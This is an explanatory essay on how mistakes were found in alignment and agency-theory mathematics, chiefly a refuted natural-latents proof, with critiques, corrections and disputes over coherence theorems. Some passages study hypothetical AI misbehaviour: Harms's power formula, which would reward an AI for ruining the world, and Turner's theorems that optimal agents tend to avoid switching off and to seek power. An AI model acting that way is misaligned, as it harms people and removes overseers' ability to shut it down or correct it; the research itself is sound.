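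Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if X and Y have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they should also have a deterministic one with error at most *n*ε, where *n* is a small number that doesn't depend on the variables. This is true when ε is zero, because the possible pairs of values then fall into separate blocks, X and Y are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Adding random noise to the label gives a latent that is only stochastic, but the deterministic one still exists. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and said that a bound of 2ε or 3ε would be fine.

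### The proof of August 2025

Nobody claimed the money. On 22 August the authors announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had proved the conjecture themselves, with *n* = 9.

Their proof begins by resampling the latent. We keep X and Y, discard Λ, and draw a replacement, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given Y. Since Λ′ depends only on Y, its second redundancy error is exactly zero. The proof also needs the other two errors to stay small, and for this it relied on a lemma from a slightly earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). According to the lemma, if both redundancy errors are at most ε before resampling, the first is at most 9ε afterwards.

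The proof used the lemma twice. Each of the three conditions on a stochastic natural latent makes two of the variables nearly independent given the third, so X, Y and Λ are interchangeable. Drawing a new X given Y while keeping Λ produces the same joint distribution as drawing a new Λ given Y while keeping X. The lemma would therefore limit the mediation error to 9ε as well.

The rest of the proof improves on Λ′ until it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other latent has a smaller error on one condition without a larger error on another. The proof then uses calculus to show that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same observations, merging them doesn't increase any of the errors. After these mergers, each value of Y goes with a single value of the latent, so H(Λ | Y) is zero. When Λ is a function of Y, H(Λ | X) equals I(Y; Λ | X), so the remaining redundancy error also limits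 the entropy. This gives a deterministic natural latent with errors of 0, at most 9ε and at most 9ε.

This all depends on one redundancy error being exactly zero. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth called the resampling step "load bearing", because Pareto-optimal latents often lack the convenient structure without it. The authors found the argument by assuming that they could set this error to zero without penalty, which they wrongly thought they had already proved.

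### The lemma's three steps

The lemma measures errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average of ln(P/Q) when outcomes follow the distribution P. It is zero when P and Q are the same. Each conditional mutual information above is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one that satisfies the corresponding independence condition exactly. The proof has three steps:

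1. **Scale the errors down.** Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability *p* and otherwise takes a constant value that carries no information. This multiplies every error by *p*. If the lemma had a counterexample, scaling would turn it into another with errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
2. **Approximate to second order.** When the errors are tiny, replace D(P‖Q) with 2Σ(√P − √Q)², where the sum runs over all outcomes.
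3. **Use Euclidean distance.** Treat the square roots of a distribution's probabilities as the coordinates of a point. The sum in step 2 is then the square of an ordinary straight-line distance. Three hops, each of average length at most √(ε/2), lead from the resampled distribution to the one it should resemble. The whole distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

The authors also searched numerically for the worst case. In their published plot, the error after resampling reached about four times the sum of the two original errors, or about 8ε. That was just inside the limit they had proved, which they hoped to lower to 4ε.

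### Why the approximation fails

The first and third steps are sound, but they don't fit together with the second. Let *u* be the relative change (√P − √Q)/√P for some outcome. That outcome contributes

P × (2*u* + *u*² + ⅔*u*³ + …)

to the KL divergence. We can ignore the cubic term only if *u* is small. The authors had shown that √P − √Q becomes small, which is a weaker condition, because the scaling in the first step shrinks √P at the same rate.

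Suppose P gives outcome 0 a probability of *z* and Q gives it 4*z*, with the remaining probability in each going to outcome 1. The square roots for outcome 0 are √*z* and 2√*z*, so the size of the change relative to √P is 1 for every *z*, and the cubic term stays two-thirds as large as the quadratic term. When *z* is 0.01, the true divergence is 0.0166 and the approximation is 0.0205. When *z* is 0.0001, they are 0.000161 and 0.000200. Both have fallen about a hundredfold, but the approximation is still almost a quarter too high.

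The approximation can be wrong by any factor, so replacing 9 with a somewhat larger number would not save the lemma, as it would if the error never exceeded a quarter. For example, if P gives outcome 0 a million times the probability that Q does, and both probabilities are tiny, the true divergence is more than six times the approximation. This factor grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Two distributions can therefore be close in the geometry of step 3 and still have a KL divergence many times larger than the distance suggests.

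A small example shows how this breaks the lemma. Let Λ be a warning light, and let X and Y each be 0 or 1. The combinations (X = 0, Y = 1) and (X = 1, Y = 1) each have a tiny probability *m*, and (X = 1, Y = 0) has almost all the remaining probability. The light comes on only in the first combination, and even then only with a small probability *s*.

- **Before resampling.** Once we know X, Y tells us nothing more about the light, so the first redundancy error is zero. If we know that Y = 1, then X does tell us something, and the second redundancy error is about *ms* bits.
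- **After resampling from Y.** The light now comes on with probability *s*/2 in both of the combinations where Y = 1. Suppose we know that X = 1, so that Y is almost certainly 0. If the light comes on, it reveals that Y is 1 after all, which is worth about log₂(1/*m*) bits. This happens with probability *ms*/2.

The first redundancy error has risen from zero to about ½log₂(1/*m*) times the larger of the original errors. If *m* is one in a million, the factor is about 10, which exceeds the limit of 9. If *m* is one in a trillion, it is about 20. The lemma excludes zero-probability combinations, but giving the missing ones tiny probabilities barely changes these figures. The example refutes the lemma but not the conjecture, because X and Y are far from independent given the light.

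### Two readers and a running commentary

Jeremy Gillen reported the flaw, on behalf of himself and Harwood, in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in mid-October 2025, about eight weeks after the authors announced the theorem. He identified the cubic term and linked to a shared notebook with a counterexample in which the error after resampling is more than ten times the larger of the original errors. He and Harwood had used sympy, which can calculate to any chosen precision, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic sometimes gave them wrong answers.

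One of the authors promised to spend the day on the problem and post updates under the comment. The first update, numbered 0, admitted that their own numerical search had found similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but they "thought it was just numerical error". One of the two readers had thought the same and spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. But the readers wanted numerical support for a tighter limit before they tried to prove one, so they had to find out where the strange values came from.

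The authors at first resisted the diagnosis, pointing out that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which goes to zero, so the cubic term might vanish. It does, but no faster than the quadratic term, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. In the next update they agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1, and that their scaling didn't ensure this.

They then adapted the readers' code to a family of distributions with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. In the limit, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the old ones was 5(*r* + 1)/11, and they could make *r* as large as they liked, so no other constant could replace 9. By update 3 they were more than 80% confident that a large part of their theory had a "fundamental and fatal flaw".

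On a smaller point, one participant in the thread tried to reproduce a ratio of 9.77 and got about 3.4. Another explained that the first figure came from dividing by the largest of the original errors and the second from dividing by their sum. The authors considered measuring errors only by their effect on predictions of X and Y, but commenters objected that this would make the redundancy conditions trivial and could hide large mediation errors. Gillen and Harwood also doubted that a new measure was necessary. They had spent most of a week looking for a counterexample to the conjecture itself and found none, and the best deterministic latent had always come within a factor of two of the stochastic one.

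The last update has a new theorem, which the authors proved with help from a language model. If we impose one redundancy condition on the original distribution and then the other, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. They had hoped for a similar result covering a much wider class of conditions, but Lorell had refuted that numerically at least a day earlier. The theorem bounds the error relative to the original distribution, but the failed lemma required a bound relative to the resampled one. The first bound doesn't imply the second because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

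### What it took to find the mistake

Harwood and Gillen explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they had started a project at Dovetail, the fellowship for agency theory, to practice proofs about natural latents. They meant to try for the $500 bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before Harwood and Gillen began. They decided to work through that proof instead, to understand each step and improve the limit of 9, not to referee it.

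They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent the next several days making sure. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part of the work. When Gillen reported the mistake, they had seven more weeks for the project. Few unpaid readers could give that much time to one proof. LessWrong's top prize for reviews of posts from 2022 was $200, which would have come to $10 an hour for the first 20 hours, even if one person had done all the reading.

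Because they wanted to improve the limit, they also had to work out where each factor in the proof came from and compare it with the worst cases they could find, which someone who only wanted to know the result would not have needed to do. The published code helped both sides, since the authors could run the counterexample, change its parameters and strengthen it within days.

Before anyone reported the flaw, another reader commented that the scaling step felt like "magic" and so was a little suspicious, although everything else made sense. One of the authors replied by explaining how they had thought of the step. The commenter had picked out the right step, but nobody found the error until two people refused to ignore a numerical counterexample.

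The lemma was short and fully written out, and a problem that carried a cash prize had drawn attention to it. A longer or less prominent argument would have needed equally determined readers and might not have attracted them.

### What the authors and readers could repair

Lorell published a partial repair on 31 October 2025. It replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two results. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no logarithm in the calculation can exceed ln 2. The square root of this measure also obeys the triangle inequality, so a proof can bound the distance between two distributions by adding up the distances through intermediate ones.

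Under the new measure, resampling sets one redundancy error to zero and keeps each of the other two errors to at most five times the sum of the three original errors. The finer version of the result limits the remaining redundancy error to (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two original redundancy errors, and sets a similar limit for mediation. In the warning-light example, the new error is only about 1.6 times the old one, however small *m* is.

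This restored a version of the lemma, but not the theorem that depended on it. The second half of the August proof also uses KL divergence, as did almost all of the authors' earlier work. Lorell didn't know whether they should switch everything to the new measure and wanted a better reason for choosing one measure over another.

Gillen and Harwood went back to the original conjecture. On 27 November Harwood pointed out that two simple kinds of deterministic latent are always available. A constant latent satisfies both redundancy conditions perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X; Y), which is small when X and Y are nearly independent. A latent that copies X has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X | Y), which is small when X and Y are nearly identical. Similarly, a copy of Y has only a redundancy error of H(Y | X). So there is always a deterministic latent whose largest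 error is the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X).

Harwood and Gillen studied two binary variables, X and Y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and calculated the ratio of the lowest total error of a deterministic latent to that of a stochastic one. If X and Y agree less than 75% of the time, a constant appears to be the best latent of either kind, so the ratio is 1. The ratio peaks at about 1.82 when they agree 89% of the time. A constant and a copy of either variable then each have a total error of half a bit, while the best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.275 bits. When X and Y agree, this stochastic latent is more likely to take their shared value, and when they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

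They described this as almost a proof for one special case. They had shown that any small change to their stochastic latent makes it worse, but hadn't ruled out a better one elsewhere. Searches over other binary distributions found no ratio above 1.82. When each variable had three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but this time the researchers investigated and found that the program had got stuck before reaching the best latent.

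Their attempts at a general proof failed. One plan was to show that no stochastic latent can have an error much smaller than all three of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X). A commenter gave a counterexample in which X and Y are random strings of 2*k* bits that share their first *k* bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but each of the three quantities equals *k* bits. Another plan treated stochastic latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones, but it gave bounds that became useless as the error approached zero.

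Five months after the announcement, the conjecture had good numerical support, a near-proof for one family of binary variables and a related lemma for a different measure of error. Gillen and Harwood thought an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two. Lorell's computer-checked proof followed in August 2026.

### Did the September paper depend on the false step?

Two weeks after announcing the theorem, and about six weeks before the flaw came to light, Wentworth and Lorell released a formal paper, *Natural Latents* (2025). *Natural Latents* asks when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Their LessWrong announcement of the paper linked to the August proof, so a reader might reasonably worry that the paper had inherited the mistake.

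It hadn't. The main theorem concerns a variable M that makes X and Y nearly independent, with error ε_med, and a variable R that either X or Y nearly determines, with error ε_red. It concludes that M nearly determines R. The authors prove this with diagrams, but a few lines of algebra give the same result without any resampling:

1. Our uncertainty about R given M, H(R | M), is the sum of H(R | M, X) and I(R; X | M).
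2. The first part is at most H(R | X), and so at most ε_red.
3. The second part is at most I(X; Y | M) + I(X; R | Y, M). The first of these terms is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(R | Y), and so at most ε_red.
4. In total, H(R | M) is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

The paper tests this on a coin tossed in two batches of 1,000. M is the coin's bias and R records whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about R, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits.

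The false theorem influenced which definition Wentworth and Lorell used. They had written in August that they expected to largely abandon stochastic natural latents, starting with a rewrite of a paper for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. In the abstract of the March 2025 version, they asked when one agent can faithfully express its latents in terms of another's. In September, they asked when one agent's latents are a function of the other's, and used the entropy conditions throughout. If the August theorem had been true, this change would have lost little generality, because wherever a stochastic natural latent existed, a deterministic one nearly as good would have existed too. The September theorems were still correct without it, but nobody knew whether they applied to every situation that the older definition covered.

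The paper's informal examples show the difference. One describes the unknown bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but under the paper's entropy condition this can be true only of a rounded bias, because no number of rolls can determine all its digits.

### How the authors marked the old posts

The authors' corrections vary from page to page. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* has a prominent notice at the top, which by October 2026 also pointed to the new proof. Below it, the authors left the original argument intact, including the sentence "At long last, we have a proof" and the section on further work that would build on the proof. The notice doesn't identify the invalid step, so a reader who wants to know which parts still hold has to follow the link to the lemma and read the comments there.

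In August 2026, ten months after Gillen's comment, the lemma's own page, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, still had no warning at the top. It opened with the claim and a promise to prove it, and a reader who stopped at the end of the proof would have had no reason to doubt the result. The counterexample was in the comments. A list of related posts included Lorell's version for the Jensen–Shannon divergence but did not indicate that it replaced a false result.

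The authors added a retraction to the announcement of the $500 bounty. However, in May 2025 they had also offered a prize for a related problem, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, with an extra $500 tied to the first bounty. In August they edited that post to say the extra money was no longer available because they had claimed the first bounty themselves. The edit was still there in December 2025, two months after they learned that their proof was wrong.

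## How were other mistakes found, and by whom?

Two readers refuted a specific step in the natural latents proof. Most other public corrections in agency theory were not of this kind. In one case the proofs existed only as sketches, so it was unclear what a reader should check. Some authors refuted their own ideas. In several disputes, all sides accept the theorem but disagree about what follows from it.

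### Proof sketches that nobody had completed

Natural latents came from a larger programme that Wentworth had been developing on the forum for several years. Its central conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds, including humans and AI systems, will learn roughly the same concepts, because only certain summaries of the world are useful for prediction. By early 2023 the programme was spread over many posts, most of which stated their theorems informally. In March 2023 Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published *Natural Abstractions*, an attempt to establish which parts Wentworth had proved.

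Chan wrote out a full proof of one theorem and Lang of another, while Jenner wrote most of the text and helped break the hypothesis into nine claims. They also met Wentworth and showed him a draft. A third theorem did not hold up, but the two they formalised did, although one still needed some technical conditions.

It comes from Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which was on the forum by mid-February 2022. The post starts from the idea that we can learn a good concept from many places. For example, we can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal. To isolate this redundant information, we repeatedly pick one variable at random and replace its value with one drawn from its distribution given all the others. Anything we can still infer about the original values after many rounds must have been stored in more than one place.

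In the post's simplest example, the two variables are a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, each variable can be restored from the other and the result is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round has roughly a 20% chance of losing the result, and after 100 rounds almost no information about it is left.

The theorem concerns systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. We can draw such a system as a graph, with lines joining the neighbours, and say that its distribution "factors over" the graph. According to the theorem, the distribution after endless resampling, given the starting values, factors over the same graph. Once we know a gear's overall rotation, the remaining vibrations should still pass only from each patch of metal to the next. The proof sketch goes roughly as follows:

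1. After enough rounds, the distribution stops changing.
2. Each new value depends only on the variable's neighbours.
3. In the final distribution, each variable is therefore independent of all the others given its neighbours.
4. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a standard result about such graphs, the final distribution factors over the graph.

Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that this sketch was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. Their critique reports this without identifying the faulty step, but step 4 has a gap. It relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to have a positive probability. In a finite system, however, resampling preserves information for ever only if some combinations have zero probability, as when the record always matches the coin. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem therefore doesn't apply to the finite systems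 in which information is preserved.

A set of gears shows that the gap matters. Suppose that a small wheel drives two large gears, one on each side, and that each large gear makes half a turn for every full turn of the wheel. The wheel's position then leaves two possible positions for each large gear, half a turn apart. Let all four combinations be equally likely, so that once we know the wheel's position, the left gear tells us nothing about the right one. Describe each large gear by two patches of metal, one touching the wheel and one behind it, and allow a little play between neighbouring parts. (Six positions for the wheel and twelve for each patch will do, if neighbours can be out of line by at most one position.)

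Resampling one part at a time lets the whole mechanism creep round, but neither large gear can jump half a turn, because its other patch holds it in place. If the large gears started in matching positions, they will still match after a million rounds, however far the mechanism has turned. Given the starting values and the wheel's current position, we can therefore work out the right gear's position from the left gear's. But the gears interact only through the wheel, so they should be independent once we know its position. Since they aren't, the final distribution doesn't factor over the graph.

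The post's main result, that distant parts of a system are independent once we know the redundant information, relies on this theorem. So did a later plan in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), where Wentworth argued that once we know the right high-level summary of a system, its low-level details should follow a maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution compatible with a few fixed averages. Such distributions are relatively easy to compute with. Wentworth offered two partial arguments for this claim and admitted that neither was fully satisfying.

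Wentworth later mentioned having a proof. It would have applied the theorem Lang formalised. That theorem requires the system to remain sparsely connected once we know the redundant information, which the resampling theorem was supposed to guarantee. By March 2023 Wentworth had told the critics that the proof was wrong and put the chance that the claim itself was false at 80%.

The author supplied the most damaging information in private conversation, and the critics made it public thirteen months after the resampling post appeared. The post still states the theorem without a correction. A note at the top warns that the proofs probably contain "subtle errors" which a suitable mathematician could patch, and an automatically generated list of links at the bottom includes the critique. Wentworth and Lorell's later *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* sketches an argument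 for a similar result in one special case, the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose parts tend to line up with their neighbours. The result holds only approximately and at low temperatures.

### How precise should a forum post be?

Jenner, Lang and Chan thought the informal style made mistakes harder to find. A critic can refute a precise claim with one counterexample, but must refute every possible meaning of an ambiguous one. Informal writing also makes it harder for readers to tell a theorem from the speculation around it.

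In the comments, Wentworth replied that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right definitions. The results would eventually have to cover finite systems, and Wentworth did not yet know how to handle approximations in them, so the sketches were precise only in the parts that seemed likely to last. Wentworth also thought that academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend when they could be learning more. One critic sympathised with both points, and admitted adding things to academic papers only to make them easier to defend, but still thought that more precision would lead to true results sooner.

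Wentworth's defence is reasonable for someone exploring alone, but it leaves the checking to other people. In the resampling post, the author says he will mostly ignore the difficulties with infinite limits, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". According to the critique, no mathematician had. The two theorems that did hold up had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote out full proofs. A mathematics journal would normally have required the author to provide them before publication.

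Twelve days after the critique appeared, Nate Soares of MIRI published a much looser review of Wentworth's research, which Soares had studied the year before. Soares had hoped to write something more careful, but lowered that standard because the careful version wasn't getting written. Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions and with trying to solve the whole alignment problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection. Soares recommended the earlier critique as the better of the two.

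A verdict like that is much harder to test than a report that a particular proof fails, but it was also useful. In LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, one of the critique's authors regretted not having conveyed an overall impression more clearly. The critique was written partly because newcomers to the field had too rosy a picture of the programme's progress. The exchange in the comments had made the two sides seem close, although the critic still considered Wentworth's writing far too optimistic.

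### Errors that authors reported themselves

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, found a serious mistake without any critic's help. In 2024 Harms began a sequence with *0. CAST*, which argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms also proposed a formula for something close to corrigibility. Under this formula, the AI maximises a person's power, which is how much better things turn out by the person's values when their actions express those values.

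To see the problem, assume that actions reveal values perfectly and that the AI can bring about any world it likes. Draw two sets of values, *v* and *w*, independently from some distribution. Let *f*(*w*, *v*) be the world the AI creates when the person's real values are *w* but their actions express *v*. The person's power is then the average of

*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*w*, *w*)).

Both terms measure a world by the standard of *v*. The person's actions express *v* in the first term's world and *w* in the second's. Harms subtracted the second term so that someone whose actions make no difference would have zero power, and expected the AI to do best by following whatever values the person's actions expressed.

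But the AI can do better by making the second term terrible. The person's real values always match their actions in that term, but usually don't in the first. The AI can therefore serve the person when values and actions differ, and ruin the world when they match. If the two draws happen to be the same, the terms cancel, so the AI isn't penalized.

Suppose there are ten equally likely sets of values. A world that satisfies one set scores 1 by that set and 0 by the others, and a ruined world scores −10 by all of them. The draws differ 90% of the time. In those cases, an obedient AI scores 1 − 0 = 1, for an average of 0.9, and the destructive AI scores 1 − (−10) = 11, for an average of 9.9. People's actions normally do reflect their values, so in practice the destructive AI would ruin the world almost every time.

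Harms noticed this the following year, while working through a toy problem at another forum user's request. The original post thanks eight people for early feedback and a ninth for close collaboration, but no researcher who had read the work seems to have spotted the flaw. Harms acknowledged that few people had scrutinised the mathematics and that, as far as Harms knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked it. Early readers may well have focused on the proposal as a whole, which doesn't depend on the formula.

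The simplest repair is to delete the second term, but Harms worried that this might encourage the AI to gather power whenever a person's instructions were ambiguous, since power is useful for most values. A more complicated formula seemed to avoid the original problem but didn't capture the ordinary meaning of power very well. Harms abandoned the formalism except as a cautionary tale, but still regarded corrigibility as a promising target. The correction also makes two criticisms of the informal argument, both of which Harms credited partly to conversations with Jeremy Gillen, who had helped find the flaw in the natural latents proof. Harms also added warnings to the original sequence, with links to the correction.

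In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell reported a different kind of failure. Their main theorem, about translating between two agents' natural latents, assumed that both agents make exactly the same predictions about what they observe. Real agents never agree exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted a version for agents whose predictions are only approximately the same. They explained that an obvious version fails.

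For example, suppose X and Y are strings of a million random bits. Alice believes they are independent. Bob agrees, except that he thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Y is an exact copy of X. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. For Alice, a constant is a perfect natural latent, because X and Y share no information. For Bob, X and Y share about 1,000 bits on average, since one time in a thousand they share a million. His natural latent is the copied string when there is one and a blank otherwise. Either string alone determines it to within about 0.011 bits. But Alice's constant carries no information about Bob's latent, which contains about 1,000 bits.

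The example depends on how we measure agreement. If Bob is right, Alice's predictions are on average about 1,000 bits worse than his by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so by that measure they disagree a great deal. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are only about 0.0014 bits worse than hers. A theorem that required the divergence to be small in both directions would exclude this pair, but it would also apply to fewer real agents.

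The authors tested an extension they wanted to be true and published the failure. No false theorem had appeared, so there was nothing to retract. A journal might not have wanted a short negative result about a theory that few mathematicians knew, but publishing it spared other researchers from relying on the extension. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves a result in the opposite direction, that any latent that is robustly natural for a mixture of several distributions is natural for each of them. This is consistent with the example, since Bob's latent works both when the strings are independent and when one is a copy. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell still assumed that the two agents had converged on the same predictions.

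### Valid theorems and disputed conclusions

The theorems that Jenner, Lang and Chan confirmed include the telephone theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be successive layers of a system, such as the layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer, with each layer affected only by the one before. The information that a layer carries about M₁ can fall from one layer to the next but can't rise, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough out, neighbouring layers therefore give almost the same probabilities for M₁. Formally, P(M₁ | M*ₙ*) converges as *n* grows.

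Wentworth sometimes cited this theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, meaning one described by a few numbers. The critique's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. It applies equally to a chain in which every layer copies the previous one perfectly, where the summary is as large as the original. Wentworth had called the low-dimensional claim "basically proven" in the resampling post, but agreed in reply to the critique that this was too strong.

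Wentworth's own example shows that information can travel a long way even if no quantity is exactly the same in neighbouring layers, contrary to a second misreading. In the example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, with a small random error each time, and throws the first away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. If each cut has a standard error of σ, the average length after *n* rounds has a standard error of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) as an estimate of the original length. This never exceeds σ, so the information survives for ever, although the averages in two successive rounds are almost certain to differ.

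The post that introduced the theorem discussed this exception at length, but a later summary by Wentworth left it out, so people who read only the summary could be misled about a correct theorem. The critics also doubted that the infinite limit was the right place to look for everyday concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases any information about it over the distance to another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and later admitted that finite distances had been harder to handle than expected.

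A longer-running dispute concerns expected utility, the average value of an agent's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
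- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four assumptions hold, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Alignment researchers have often gone further and concluded that a sufficiently capable AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, because any other agent could end up with less than it might have had. Thornley describes this as a claim that advanced agents will satisfy the four assumptions.

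In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objected to how people supported this conclusion. According to Thornley, AI safety writers had for about fifteen years cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one. Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is valid, but it assumes the four properties and does not show that an agent without them will suffer a loss.

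Completeness is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose someone has no preference between a mountain holiday and a seaside one, and adding $10 to either doesn't give them one. They may start with the mountain holiday plus $10, swap it for the seaside holiday, then swap that for the mountain holiday without the money. Each swap seems acceptable, but they have lost $10. They can avoid this without completing their preferences by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the mountain holiday plus $10, they would refuse the mountain holiday alone.

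Some replies were about the word "theorem". One commenter used a broader definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder: if an agent isn't harming itself in a certain sense, we can view it as having a certain kind of coherence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem seems to qualify by that standard. Another commenter compared Thornley's argument to saying that Arrow's impossibility theorem isn't about voting because it assumes some properties of a good voting system. Thornley answered that the post defined the term at the start. In the EA Forum discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic called the title wrong and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that agents without it would lose out.

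The argument over the title matters less than who has to justify completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid the loss, anyone predicting that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility needs a further reason to expect those systems to have complete preferences. The way developers train them may provide one, but the theorem doesn't. Thornley wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and needed a member's help to put it on the Alignment Forum. The forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists it beside a newer post by Wentworth and Lorell, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, so work on results of this kind has continued.

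The same page lists a post by Alex Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking raise a similar problem. In a simple case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign rewards to the four outcomes at random, without favouring any of them, the probability that the best outcome requires staying on is 3/4, so an optimal agent stays on for most rewards. Turner's results extend this reasoning to larger decision problems in which some choices keep more options open.

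"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alex Turner and four co-authors, appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its theorems assume that the agent acts optimally and that the distribution of rewards has a suitable symmetry. Applying them to a neural network requires a further argument, because the network may not act optimally or pursue its reward at all, and its developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner has since argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward. Peer review can confirm theorems like these, but it does little to stop readers from applying them where their assumptions fail.

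### Who finds mistakes, and how many remain?

| Claim | Problem | Who reported it | Time taken | Original page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling keeps interactions local | Incorrect proof sketch | Wentworth, through Jenner, Lang and Chan | 13 months | No correction |
| Distant parts interact through a small, exact summary | The telephone theorem doesn't imply it | Jenner, Lang and Chan | About 18 months | Discusses exactness, but later summaries didn't |
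| An AI that maximises a formula for human power will be obedient | The formula rewards ruining the world | Harms | Over a year | Warnings with a link |
| Agents that nearly agree have similar natural latents | Counterexample | Wentworth and Lorell | Found before they published a proof | None needed |
| Theorems show that agents must maximise expected utility | They assume the disputed properties | Thornley | About 15 years | No single original |

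Authors played a large part in finding these mistakes. The outsiders who found them often had support that gave them time to read. Lang worked on the critique during a training programme for alignment researchers, Thornley had the philosophy fellowship, and the readers who refuted the natural latents proof were working on a fellowship project. No editor had asked any of them to check a particular result.

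We can't infer from these cases how often the forum's theorems are wrong, because they include only mistakes that someone found, considered worth reporting and described in public. They would not include an error in a post that nobody checked, or one that an author fixed after a private message. To estimate the rate, someone would need to pick theorems at random and have experts check every one, including those that attracted no comments.

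Refereed mathematics has the same difficulty, and some of its errors have lasted much longer. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a peer-reviewed theorem connecting geometry with higher-dimensional algebra. Carlos Simpson publicly argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky believed it was correct until 2013. He later said the episode was one of his reasons for turning to computer-checked proofs. This single case doesn't give an error rate for journals either.

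## What happens to long mathematical sequences that few people check?

The two readers who refuted the natural latents lemma needed about 20 hours, even though the argument was short and every step was written out. Some work in agency theory is much longer. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began posting infra-Bayesianism, a version of probability theory for agents that can't model their whole environment, in August 2020. Its posts and proofs would take about a working day just to read. Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a theory of time and causation from 2021, is far shorter but also builds one definition on another. Both attracted plenty of interest but little checking of their proofs.

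### Replacing one probability with a set

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual proofs that such an agent will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Kosoy point out that this assumption can't hold for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent, and may contain other things more complex than the agent, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe the world exactly.

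Their solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, "every other bit is a 0" gives no information about the remaining bits. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward across the set, and chooses the action with the highest value. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Adding the mixtures never changes the worst case, because a mixture's expected reward lies between those of the distributions it combines.

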